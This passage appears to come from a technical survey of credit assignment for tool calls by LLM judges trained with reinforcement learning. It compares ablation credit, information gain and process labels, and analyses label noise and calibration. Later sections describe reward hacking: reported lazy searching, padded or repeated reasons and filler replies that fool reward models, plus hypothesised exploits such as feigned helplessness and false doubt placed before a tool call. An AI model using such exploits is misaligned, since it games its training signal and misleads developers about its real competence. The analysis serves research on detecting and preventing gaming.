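The two verdicts are correlated because both follow the same earlier text. Suppose that by the time of the call, the judge's reasoning has brought the probability of a correct verdict to 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.1 in the other half. Accuracy is still 0.5 overall, but the correlation is 0.64, so a useless call gets +1 in only 9% of runs and −1 in another 9%. But this early commitment also hides the effect of useful calls.

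A developer can also correlate the two verdicts by using the same random number for both. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns verdict A if the number is below A's probability. A call that leaves the probability unchanged then always gets 0. If A is correct, a search that raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.85 gets +1 in 35% of cases and never gets −1. *From Reasoning to Agentic* notes that sharing random numbers can change the variance of such a comparison without changing what it measures. Sharing works well for a one-token verdict. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which reruns agents from chosen steps to find the cause of a failure, warns that sharing is hard when the contexts diverge, because the same number no longer leads to the same choice.

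Reading the probability of the correct verdict removes this noise and leaves only the chance variation in what the tool returns. In the simplified biography example, the measured effect of the search has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.65 for two independently sampled verdicts. A developer would need about 21 times as many calls to get the same precision from sampled verdicts.

### Restarting a run from its text

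Methods that resample the rest of a run usually feed the saved text back into the model. The model then recomputes its internal state, and small rounding differences can change which words it samples next. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how this affects single tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems. The study chose tokens where the model was nearly undecided, swapped each for its closest alternative, and compared the results of up to 16 continuations.

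Even two passes from the same stored state, with the same random seeds, disagreed about whether a token's credit was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of cases with a measurable effect. Feeding the text back in raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of these changes were between zero and a nonzero value. Credit switched between positive and negative in at most 6.2% of all cases with a measurable effect. The average shift was −0.011, which is consistent with zero, so the changes look like sampling error rather than bias.

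The noise still matters when a method keeps only the highest scores, as ICA does with the top 10% of its evidence. Matteson selected tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value, using both the stored state and re-fed text. Depending on the set-up, 34% to 90% of the tokens selected either way were selected both ways. For two passes from the stored state, the overlap was 63% to 96%. Software whose rounding doesn't depend on how the server batches requests removed the differences completely. If a developer draws new random seeds for each arm anyway, re-feeding probably adds little error, because it acts much like drawing another sample.

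A more serious problem arises when the text omits something that affects the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* shows that even the sign of a call's credit can then be impossible to determine from logged runs. For example, suppose a judge searches in half of its runs, whether it searches depends on some unrecorded factor, and every verdict is right. Perhaps the runs with a search would have failed without it, or perhaps the runs without a search would have failed with one. The logs are identical in both cases, but searching raises accuracy by 0.5 in the first and lowers it by 0.5 in the second.

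This is a risk for methods that compare existing runs, such as TAPO and ICA. Restarting from the same state avoids it.

### What wrong preference labels do

Ablation credit and information gain, the change in the log-probability of the correct verdict, both depend on the reference label. Suppose a share $e$ of two-way labels is flipped at random. A judge with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

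$$a'=(1-e)\,a+e\,(1-a)=e+(1-2e)\,a$$

so any difference in accuracy shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. If 20% of labels are wrong, an effect of 0.35 looks like 0.21 on average. On a single prompt, the effect is either +0.35 or −0.35, depending on whether the label is right. Sampling more continuations for a mislabelled prompt only measures the wrong number more precisely. The errors average out over different prompts.

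The advantages in outcome-only GRPO shrink by the same factor on average, because with rewards of 0 and 1, flipping the label reverses the sign of every advantage in the group without changing its size.

Wrong labels distort information gain more. The search for the birth year gets 0.531 when the label is right and −1.204 when it is wrong. If a fraction $e$ of labels are wrong, its average gain is $0.531-1.735\,e$, which is negative once $e$ exceeds 31%. A more decisive search, which raises the probability of the correct verdict from 0.50 to 0.99, gets negative credit on average once 15% of labels are wrong.

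| Labels flipped | Accuracy difference, 0.50 to 0.85 | Information gain, 0.50 to 0.85 | Information gain, 0.50 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 | 0.531 | 0.683 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.357 | 0.224 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.184 | −0.236 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.010 | −0.695 |

This happens because the average log-probability of the label is highest when the judge's probability equals the fraction of labels that are correct. If 20% are wrong, the best probability is 0.80, and a call that makes the judge much more certain than that lowers the average. Differences in plain probabilities shrink only by a factor of $1-2e$, which is another reason to prefer them for two-way verdicts.

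Real labelling errors are rarely random. People who don't check dates may prefer biography B because it is better written. If 60% of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the factor $1-2e$ is −0.2, and training would discourage the search that finds the right year. Collecting more pairs from the same labellers wouldn't help. Pairs with a planted error avoid this problem, because the developer knows which response is worse.

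In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled every step in the runs of tool-using agents and agreed on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. If the labels are binary and the labellers' errors are independent, this much disagreement means that each is wrong about 5.8% of the time, which would shrink accuracy differences to 0.88 of their true size. The agreement rate can't reveal mistakes that both labellers make. Preferences between whole responses probably vary more, because they also depend on taste.

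### When a strong model repairs earlier mistakes

Developers often label a reasoning step by having a model, called the completer, finish the solution several times from that point. A completer that is good at noticing mistakes can reach the right answer even from a wrong step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Athena* while training a process reward model that scores reasoning about images and text but does not call tools. They counted a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations reached the right answer.

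On a sample of 50 problems with human labels, single completers labelled 78.2% to 84.7% of steps correctly. Stronger models did better, but they sometimes reached the right answer after a bad step, while weaker ones sometimes failed after a good step. When Wang and colleagues kept only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agreed, accuracy rose to 93.8%–95.2%. Two strong completers together reached only 85.6%, presumably because they made similar mistakes.

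In a preliminary test, a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, served as the strong completer. It reached the right answer so reliably that more than 98% of steps counted as correct. In PRM800K, a large mathematics dataset, people marked 76% of steps as good, 12% as neutral and 12% as bad. The problems were not the same, but a method that labels fewer than 2% of steps as incorrect clearly misses many errors.

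More sampling makes this bias worse. If each continuation from a bad step has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of eight will reach it 94% of the time. The rule is useless for a judge that chooses between two responses, because guessing produces at least one correct verdict in eight tries 99.6% of the time. A developer should use the share of correct verdicts instead.

Whether the completer's repairs bias the estimates depends on what the credit is for. If the judge completes its own runs, its ability to recover from a misleading page is part of the true advantage of the call that found the page, but the credit then doesn't show whether the call was sound. As the judge gets better at recovering, the effect of each call shrinks and the estimates need more continuations, roughly four times as many each time the effect halves.

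Filtering out doubtful labels improved the reward model modestly. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 filtered samples and used it to choose among eight solutions to each problem in the image benchmark MathVista. This raised accuracy to 74.8%, compared with 73.6% for a model trained on 5,000 random samples. Giving bad steps some extra weight in training on the filtered set raised accuracy to 75.2%, close to the 75.5% they got from 300,000 unfiltered samples. Most of the saving in data therefore came from needing fewer samples than expected, whether or not they were filtered.

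### Learned value models

A learned value model, or critic, avoids continuations altogether. Its predictions have little sampling error, but they can be wrong in systematic ways.

*VinePPO* tested such a critic against 256 continuations from each reasoning step. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in results, which is good by the usual measure. But when used to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same point, it did little better than chance for most of training. A critic can explain most of the variance by separating easy problems from hard ones, while credit depends on the much smaller differences between steps on the same problem.

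Kumar and colleagues argue that CARL avoids this weakness. Their critic scores the text only before and after tool outputs and notes, so a run usually has fewer than ten such points, and the text changes a lot between them. The critic's prediction rose after 79.4% of the notes that extracted information and fell after 72.1% of the notes that lost an answer the tool had returned.

This is a plausible reply, but the tests were different. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the critic's estimates changed correctly when the text changed. Their critic explained 52% of the variance after its initial training and 79% at the end, so by that measure it was no better than the critic in *VinePPO*. They did not test whether it could rank alternative queries from the same point, which is harder. A judge's critic would need that test, because a developer wants to know which of two searches was better.

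CARL also shows that accepting some bias can be worthwhile if it reduces noise. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much of what happens after a step counts towards its credit. At 0, a step's credit is the change in the critic's prediction, which has little noise but includes all of the critic's errors. At 1, it is the final result minus the prediction before the step, which on average removes the effect of those errors but adds noise from everything that follows. A 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.0% over five benchmarks with $\lambda=0$, 48.1% with 0.1 and 40.9% with 1.

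### Calibration of the verdict probability

Information gain assumes that the judge's probability for a verdict matches how often that verdict is right. Suppose a search always raises the judge's probability for one of the verdicts from 0.50 to 0.85. If that verdict is right 85% of the time, the judge is well calibrated and the search gets an average credit of 0.270.

An overconfident judge might report 0.97 instead, which doubles the log-odds. The search is just as useful, but its average credit falls to 0.142 because the rare mistakes are penalized much more heavily. If the log-odds triple, the judge reports 0.995 and the average credit is −0.09, so training would discourage a search that raises accuracy by 35 points. If credit is computed from plain probabilities, the average stays positive and rises from 0.245 to 0.33 when the log-odds double.

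Underconfidence has the opposite effect on plain probabilities. Kumar and colleagues found underconfidence in a critic they had first trained on randomly chosen runs. It ranked questions fairly well, but its predictions changed only about 0.4 times as much as the true chance of success. A search that raised that chance from 0.50 to 0.85 would then appear to raise it by only 0.14 instead of 0.35.

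The critic's calibration error, measured as the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.043 after initial training on a selected mix of runs, 0.137 after training on random runs and 0.238 without any initial training. CARL's lead over the PPO baseline on HotpotQA grew from 1.7 to 5.1 points as calibration improved. These figures describe a critic for question-answering agents. A judge's forced verdict is a different kind of prediction and might be better or worse calibrated.

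A developer can check a judge's calibration by collecting forced verdicts on pairs with reliable labels, grouping them by the probability the judge gave, and comparing that probability with each group's accuracy. If the judge's log-odds are all too extreme by the same factor, dividing them by that factor corrects the gains. The developer has to repeat the check during training, because rewarding verdicts can make the judge more confident without making it more accurate. The check should also cover verdicts forced before, between and after calls, since a judge may be well calibrated when it has all the evidence but not when training software interrupts it.

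### How well models label calls

Process labels, such as the necessity and quality marks behind TRM, have little sampling error if the labelling model answers consistently. Their errors come mostly from the labelling model's biases. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a test with 984 cases, each containing the history of an agent's run, a correct next action and a plausible but wrong one. A labeller that guesses at random would pick the correct action half the time.

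| Labeller | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Process reward models for mathematics or web browsing | 49.2% to 52.8% |
| General models used through an API (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 73.2% to 75.1% |
| A 4-billion-parameter model trained on tool steps with GRPO | 78.6% |

Process reward models for other tasks were almost useless on tool calls. The specialised model's lead over the general ones comes from BFCL, one of the benchmark's four parts, which also supplied some of that model's training data. The specialised model scored 86.4% on BFCL, while the three general models scored 41% to 46%. On the other three parts, it averaged 76.0%, compared with 84% to 85% for the general models.

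A score below 50% on a two-way choice suggests that a model consistently disagrees with the benchmark about what counts as correct, and asking the same model again wouldn't help. In one BFCL case, an agent wanted to copy files to another directory. The rejected call matched that intention but broke a rule of the copying tool, which accepted only files in the current directory. A labeller who judges the intention alone would approve that call. Biased labels can do harm. Li and colleagues found that using models with less than 50% accuracy to choose among eight candidates often made agents worse.

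How often models agree with people depends heavily on the task. Li and colleagues found 96% agreement with human judgments on a random sample of 100 cases that had passed a vote by three models, but the vote had removed many doubtful cases. In *AgentProcessBench*, three reference models matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, well below the 89.1% agreement between experts. Finding the one step that caused a failure is even harder, and *Causal Agent Replay* cites an accuracy of about 14% for language models on that task.

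Zhang also had a 72-billion-parameter model label each action −1, 0 or 1, and compared the labels with credit from rerunning the agent. The median rank correlation within a run was only 0.114 when the reruns used three continuations per action, but noise in the reruns would have lowered it even if the labels were good. With 16 continuations, the median was 0.775, but only 13 of the 43 runs had enough variation to compute it, and the uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 0.775. The labels seem to track the effects of actions to some extent, but this test can't show how closely.

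Labels may also drift during training. *Agent-as-a-Coach* warns that a model scoring one call at a time has no memory of its earlier scores, so it can't detect a change in its standards. The paper proposes giving the model a record of past scores but doesn't measure this drift. If the labelling model and its instructions stay fixed, its standard for an identical call should too, but the judge being trained may start to write calls that the labeller scores too highly.

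Subtracting a group mean during the update removes a shift in the labeller's scores that affects all calls equally, but it doesn't remove a growing preference for certain wording. A developer can check whether the labeller has changed by having it score the same set of calls at regular intervals. Detecting a change in how accurately it labels the judge's new calls requires fresh human labels.

### The three methods side by side

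The entries for ablation credit assume that the judge rewrites the rest of the run after the output is removed.

| | Ablation credit | Information gain | Process labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | high, with a standard error of about 0.16 for 16 continuations per arm | low, because there is no need to sample a verdict | low if the labeller is consistent |
| Main bias | too little credit for calls that the judge can repeat or do without | miscalibrated probabilities and early commitment to a verdict | the labeller's own idea of a good call |
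| Extra generation | the rest of the run, many times for each call | almost none | none by the judge, but a labelling model has to read the run |
| Reference label | needed | needed, and flipped labels do more damage with logarithms | not always needed |

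## Whether call-level credit is harder to game than outcome-only reward

A judge games its reward when it earns more without judging any better. Outcome-only reward leaves plenty of room for this, because a random verdict between two responses is right half the time, and a simple cue can do better. If the label favours the longer response in 70% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one earns 0.70 on average without checking any facts.

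### How judges earn reward without evidence

Correct verdicts often come with bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human annotators. The reasons were flawed in 26.1% of correct verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.2% of those by a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, right answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning, because a solver is unlikely to reach the right number by luck. Using a different test on the same preference data, *R-Align* (2026) reports higher rates of correct verdicts with unsound reasons, at 40.0% for one judge and 59.0% for another.

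Outcome-only training can make this worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split experts' explanations into separate points and measured how many a judge found. The share it found fell from 25.1% to 21.1% during outcome-only training, while the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When the reward also depended on matching the experts' points, the judge found 37.2% of them and such praise almost disappeared. The two training runs earned nearly the same outcome reward throughout, so a developer watching only that reward would have missed the difference.

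In one test case, the task was to write advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the right response, so their outcome-only reward is the same. But o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini gave the response credit for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

None of these judges had tools, so the results don't test tool calls directly. They may still apply, because a tool call is another check that a judge can skip when an easier cue predicts the label almost as well.

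Developers can make some simple shortcuts less rewarding without scoring tool calls. If a judge earns the reward only when it is right in both response orders, independent guesses succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%, and always picking the first response never succeeds. But a preference for longer responses still earns 0.70. *Judging the Justification* (2026) goes further by checking whether a judge's reasons are valid and support its verdict. When several sampled judgments reach the same correct verdict, training favours those with better reasons. This raised accuracy across both orders by up to 14.8 points.

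### OpenReward with and without a tool bonus

The most direct evidence on tool calls comes from a reward model that searches. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. They built about 27,000 training pairs by having a language model answer each question twice, once with a reference document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. Training used GRPO with five runs per pair, and the reward for a run was

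$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \mathrm{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\cdot\lambda\cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards choosing the right tool, such as the paper search for a research question. The sign term is also 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a run with a wrong verdict gets no tool bonus. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. Hu and colleagues compared this reward with three others.

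| Reward | What the judge learned |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "lazy searching": it avoided tools, wrote less and became noticeably less accurate |
| Tool bonus without the gate | it searched too much, in training and in evaluation |
| Gated bonus, weight raised from 0.5 to 1 | about the same as with a weight of 0.5 |

The lazy searching may have come partly from the training pairs. In one pair printed by Hu and colleagues, a response begins with a statement that the provided information doesn't cover the topic, followed by an answer from general knowledge. A judge could spot a response like that without searching. Outcome-only reward doesn't always lead to lazy tool use, since TIR-Judge learned to use Python well with a reward that never scored how useful a call was.

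The claim that the weight hardly matters is less well supported. The two weights gave average accuracies of 89.60 and 86.90 on the new test sets, and Hu and colleagues report no significant difference in a t-test. But those sets contain about 2,000 pairs, so a gap of 2.7 points is roughly 2.5 standard errors if the two judges' mistakes are independent. A test over individual pairs would probably have found a significant difference. Hu and colleagues may instead have compared the averages of the three datasets, which would make the test very weak.

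The main results list 91.33 for OpenReward, which matches neither figure, so the comparison may have used different checkpoints or settings. Hu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and they don't say in the text how many searches were made under any of the rewards. They define the tool score as 1 or 0, but the range they give for the ungated reward starts at −0.5, which would require a negative tool score. The direction of the results is plausible, but their size is uncertain.

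The weight might have little effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Once every run in a group uses the right tool, the gated reward is $1+\lambda$ for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as outcome-only reward, whatever the weight. The bonus affects the advantages only when some runs in a group use the right tool and others don't.

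OpenReward adds its tool bonus to a single reward for the whole run, so it doesn't credit individual calls. It shows that a tool bonus can change how often a judge searches, and that the change can go too far.

In *VTool-R1*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report similar failures in an agent that answers questions about charts and tables and can edit the image once before it answers. The agent avoided tools altogether when they penalised incorrect tool use, and when they rewarded successful calls, it made calls that met the criteria but contributed nothing to its reasoning. They give no figures for either failure and trained their final agent on outcomes alone.

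### What a gate prevents and what it costs

A gate reduces the reward for pointless calls but doesn't eliminate it. The table gives the reward for a run whose tool score is 1 if it makes an approved call and 0 if it makes none. The last column multiplies the tool score by the outcome, as Wang and colleagues do with their score for reasons.

| Run | Outcome only | Ungated bonus of 0.5 | Gated bonus of 0.5 | Product |
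|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, approved call | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Right verdict, no call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, approved call | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, no call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a gate, a call that earns the tool score but doesn't affect the verdict adds 0.5 to the expected reward. With a gate, it adds 0.5 times the judge's accuracy, or 0.25 for a judge that is guessing and 0.45 for one that is right 90% of the time. The gate therefore protects least against rewarding such calls when the judge is accurate.

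Multiplying the outcome reward by the call-level credit removes the reward for guessing without a call, but it also forces the judge to call a tool even when it could judge the pair reliably by reading. Multiplying makes more sense when the second score is for the judge's reasons, since every verdict should have a reason but not all of them need a tool.

The main drawback of a gate is that a good call gets no credit when the verdict is wrong. For example, suppose that in a group of eight runs on the biographies, six are right and all six searched for the birth year. Of the two wrong runs, one also searched and found the page, and the other never searched. With the gated bonus, the wrong run that searched gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as under outcome-only reward. With the ungated bonus, it gets −1.24 and the run that never searched gets −2.14, so the bonus distinguishes the good search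 from no search, though both advantages are still negative.

Gating did help in the RM-NLHF experiments, in which Wang and colleagues trained a judge without tools to give the same main reasons as human annotators. Average accuracy was 61.6% with outcome reward alone, 62.8% when any verdict could earn the extra reward, and 64.8% when only correct verdicts could. They justify the gate by noting that a wrong verdict nearly always comes with flawed reasons. But a wrong verdict can still follow good tool calls. A judge can find the right page and then misread it, and Dou's search agents often read useful documents in runs that failed.

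Some methods for training search agents use a looser rule. *InfoAgent* (2025) gives failed runs a bonus for the needed information they found, but only a correct answer can earn the highest score. *Fathom-DeepResearch* credits new searches in wrong runs and penalises redundant calls even in correct ones. Either rule would give a judge some reward for finding the birth year even if its verdict was wrong, but would also let it earn reward without judging well.

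Penalties also need gates. *SAAS* (2026), which trains search agents, penalizes searches only in fully correct runs. If a question needs searching, *SAAS* penalizes only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct run. This rule would fail on questions with only two possible answers. If two of eight runs guess without searching, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is right. The minimum is then zero, and the rule penalizes every correct run that looked up the birth year.

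### Why adding up step scores invites padding

A call-level reward becomes easier to game if the model can earn it many times in one run. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied this in models that solve mathematics problems without tools. A process reward model scored every step, and training first used the sum of those scores. Steps spent thinking about the problem scored well, but steps that tried to solve it were often wrong and scored badly, so the solver learned to write only the thinking. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training.

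The same thing could happen with tool calls. Suppose one run makes three approved calls worth 0.8 each, then reasons badly about the verdict and gets −0.5. Another makes one approved call worth 0.8, then reasons well and gets 0.9. The first run totals 1.9 and the second 1.7, so the run with the worse reasoning scores higher.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the worst step in a run of $n$ steps, the return is

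$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

Good steps can no longer make up for a bad one, and in the example the minimums are −0.5 and 0.8. With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. But when the process reward model was the only source of reward, gaming returned around step 270. The solver wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and the process reward model gave them high scores.

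Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The resulting 7-billion-parameter solver averaged 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for process rewards alone and 48.3% for outcome rewards on every problem. Nearly all of its lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two each scored 60.0%. Without AMC23, all three averages are between 45.3% and 46.0%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a few outcome rewards prevent gaming than that they improve accuracy.

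The minimum is less suitable for crediting tool calls. If the search for the birth year scores 0.9, the reworded search 0.1, the word count 0.8 and the verdict 0.85, both searches get a return of 0.1 and everything afterwards gets 0, so training can no longer distinguish the good search from the redundant one. Further calls can only lower the minimum, which gives the judge an incentive to stop early, much as pooled normalisation did for TRM's agents.

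A cap is a simpler way to prevent padding. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives its search agent a bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30, and also depends on the quality of the answer. That cap would be far too high for a judge that makes two or three calls. TRM also adds up later scores, but with GRPO it gives them a weight of only 0.01, which leaves little to gain from padding.

### Ablation credit and deliberate helplessness

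A judge can raise its ablation credit by getting better with a tool's output or by getting worse without it.

Suppose the judge can recall the birth year and would pick the right biography 95% of the time without searching. A search raises this to 97% and earns 0.02. But if the judge writes, in the same turn as the call, that it can't choose without the result, it will guess when the developer blanks the output and be right half the time. The same search then earns 0.47. The final verdict is no more accurate, and the judge now guesses whenever the search engine fails.

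Rewarding the difference between the scores before and after a tool call gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly before the call, since that makes the call look more valuable. This exploit is only hypothetical so far, but *TACO* reports a related one. Its model gave early answers under a summed reward, which creates the opposite incentive.

Using a frozen copy of the judge for the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because the frozen copy also reads the sentence about being unable to choose. A better defence is to let some searches return nothing during training and reward the verdict as usual, so that being unable to choose without results lowers the judge's reward. The developer can also compare several calls made from the same point, as C3 does, because anything the judge wrote before that point affects them all equally. Words written as part of the call can still affect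 the comparison.

A developer can easily check for gaming by measuring the judge's accuracy on the same held-out pairs with tools switched on and with tools switched off. If ablation credit rises because accuracy with tools has risen, the calls have become more useful, but if it rises because accuracy without tools has fallen, the judge is gaming the score.

### Information gain and false doubt

A judge could earn more information gain by starting from a lower probability. If it writes a few doubts before the search and they lower the probability of verdict A from 0.50 to 0.20, a search that raises it to 0.85 earns 1.447 instead of 0.531, even though the search is no better.

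If the developer also scores the reasoning before the call, the doubts subtract 0.916 and the total is 0.531 again. But the judge can still move credit from its reasoning to its call, so the developer has to train on both scores.

When the trained judge is also the scorer, the usual training update gives it little reason to learn to start out less confident. All the runs in a group start from the same prompt, so they share the same starting probability, and no choice made within a run can change it. Starting confidence could still fall as a side effect, if a judge that has learned to write doubts also becomes less sure before it writes anything. None of the search agents trained on information gain is reported to have done this.

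Plain probabilities have a different weakness in that they reward overconfidence when the search is usually right. If the judge samples its verdict from those probabilities, the extra confidence also makes it right more often, so the judge isn't gaming the reward at the expense of accuracy. But the overconfidence destroys its calibration, which matters if anyone uses its confidence later.

Freezing the scorer prevents the judge from influencing how it is scored, but the scorer becomes less accurate as the judge's writing changes. In the RM-NLHF experiments, the scorer was a separate model that predicted how well a judge's reasons matched those of people. When Wang and colleagues froze it, its accuracy declined during training, and regular updates prevented this. The judges' final averages differed by only 0.6 points for one base model (55.5% and 54.9%) and 0.9 points for another (63.6% and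 62.7%). Updating the scorer at intervals, as TIPS does, seems a reasonable compromise.

Telescoping doesn't stop every pointless search, because a repeated search that changes nothing gets no reward or penalty. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) bases its step reward on newly acquired facts, so repeated searches already earn zero. It still adds a penalty for them and gives no outcome reward to an answer without any recorded facts. A similar rule on outcome rewards would stop a judge from guessing without evidence, but the judge might satisfy it by recording one irrelevant fact.

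### Process labels and calls written for the labeller

Process labels have the longest record of being gamed, although mostly when scoring reasons and solution steps rather than tool calls. In the RM-NLHF experiments, Wang and colleagues first scored the judge by the share of human reasons it found, and the judge began listing far too many reasons. They switched to F1, which also penalises irrelevant reasons, but after longer training the judge began to repeat identical ones. Its responses became very long, and the reward for its reasons rose while the outcome reward fell.

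They then told the scoring model to check for repetition first. This kind of check catches exact copies, but a model can learn to evade it. When Cheng and colleagues withheld reward from highly repetitive solutions, the solver learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition measure missed. A judge could similarly keep rewording its search for the same birth year. A duplicate check that compares what the calls are looking for, like the one for evidence paths, is harder to evade than one that compares their wording.

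*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of the same risk in an agent that runs commands. If a labeller expects repeated attempts to fix a problem, the agent can fake them by running the same test command several times. To prevent this, the paper uses fixed rules that detect repeated or empty commands. A violation scores −1 and a clean call scores 0, so the agent can't collect reward by satisfying the rules. But a judge that makes no calls never breaks a rule, and VTool-R1's agent stopped making calls when it faced only penalties. Rules that only penalise therefore need some other reward that makes useful calls worthwhile.

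TaTToo's tool reward has no gate, yet it made the judge more accurate, which suggests that the content of the label matters as much as the gate. Using a tool's output correctly is harder to fake than choosing the right tool, which is all OpenReward's bonus requires.

| Method | Likely exploit | Evidence so far | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation credit | doing badly without the output | argument only; *TACO* saw early answers under a different reward | reward verdicts when tools return nothing; audit with tools off |
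| Information gain | writing doubts before a call | argument only | score the reasoning too; refresh a frozen scorer |
| Process labels | repeated or superficial calls | seen in VTool-R1's calls, in judges' reasons and in solvers' steps | duplicate checks, gates, fresh human labels |

The lack of observed gaming for ablation credit and information gain is weak evidence that they are hard to game, because developers have tried them on few models, mostly in short training runs. Short runs can miss gaming that starts late. Cheng and colleagues' solver trained normally for more than 200 steps before it began to write "Thank you".

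### When a second score narrows the room for gaming

The argument for call-level credit as a safeguard has four premises. The first is that a model can earn outcome-only reward without evidence. The experiments on judges' reasons support this well, and OpenReward's lazy searching supports it for tools.

To be harder to game than outcome-only reward, call-level credit must also make guessing less attractive. It often doesn't, because a judge that guesses makes no calls to score and keeps its full outcome reward. OpenReward's bonus discouraged guessing only because runs that used the right tool received more reward than runs that used none. A developer who credits individual calls also has to score the decision not to call, as TACA does.

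The third premise, that the call score doesn't share the verdict's blind spots, fails for ablation credit and information gain because both use the same reference label as the outcome reward. If annotators preferred longer responses, a call that counts words would earn a high information gain, and the call score would reinforce the shortcut of judging by length. Process labels can avoid this, since a labeller can recognise a good search whatever the reference label is. But because process labels are independent of the reference label, the model could learn to game them separately.

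Finally, gaming the call score has to lose the judge more reward than it gains. The weight, the gate and the cap can guarantee a minimum accuracy. Suppose the best possible judge has accuracy $a^*$, and the total call score $S$ for a run lies between 0 and 1. With an ungated reward of outcome plus $\lambda S$, the policy with the highest expected reward must have an expected reward of at least $a^*$. At most $\lambda$ of that can come from calls, so its accuracy is at least $a^*-\lambda$. With a gate, its expected reward is still at least $a^*$ but at most $1+\lambda$ times its accuracy, so its accuracy is at least $a^*/(1+\lambda)$.

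| Weight $\lambda$ | Lowest accuracy without a gate | Lowest accuracy with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0.45 |

These figures are worst cases, which assume that $a^*$ is 0.90 and that training finds the policy with the highest reward. OpenReward's judges did far better with gated weights of 0.5 and 1. Even in the worst case, a small weight protects accuracy almost as well without a gate as with one, and omitting the gate means a good search still gets some reward when the verdict is wrong. A large weight needs a gate, and even then it can leave a judge close to guessing. If the call scores add up without a cap, neither guarantee holds, because enough approved calls can outweigh any verdict.
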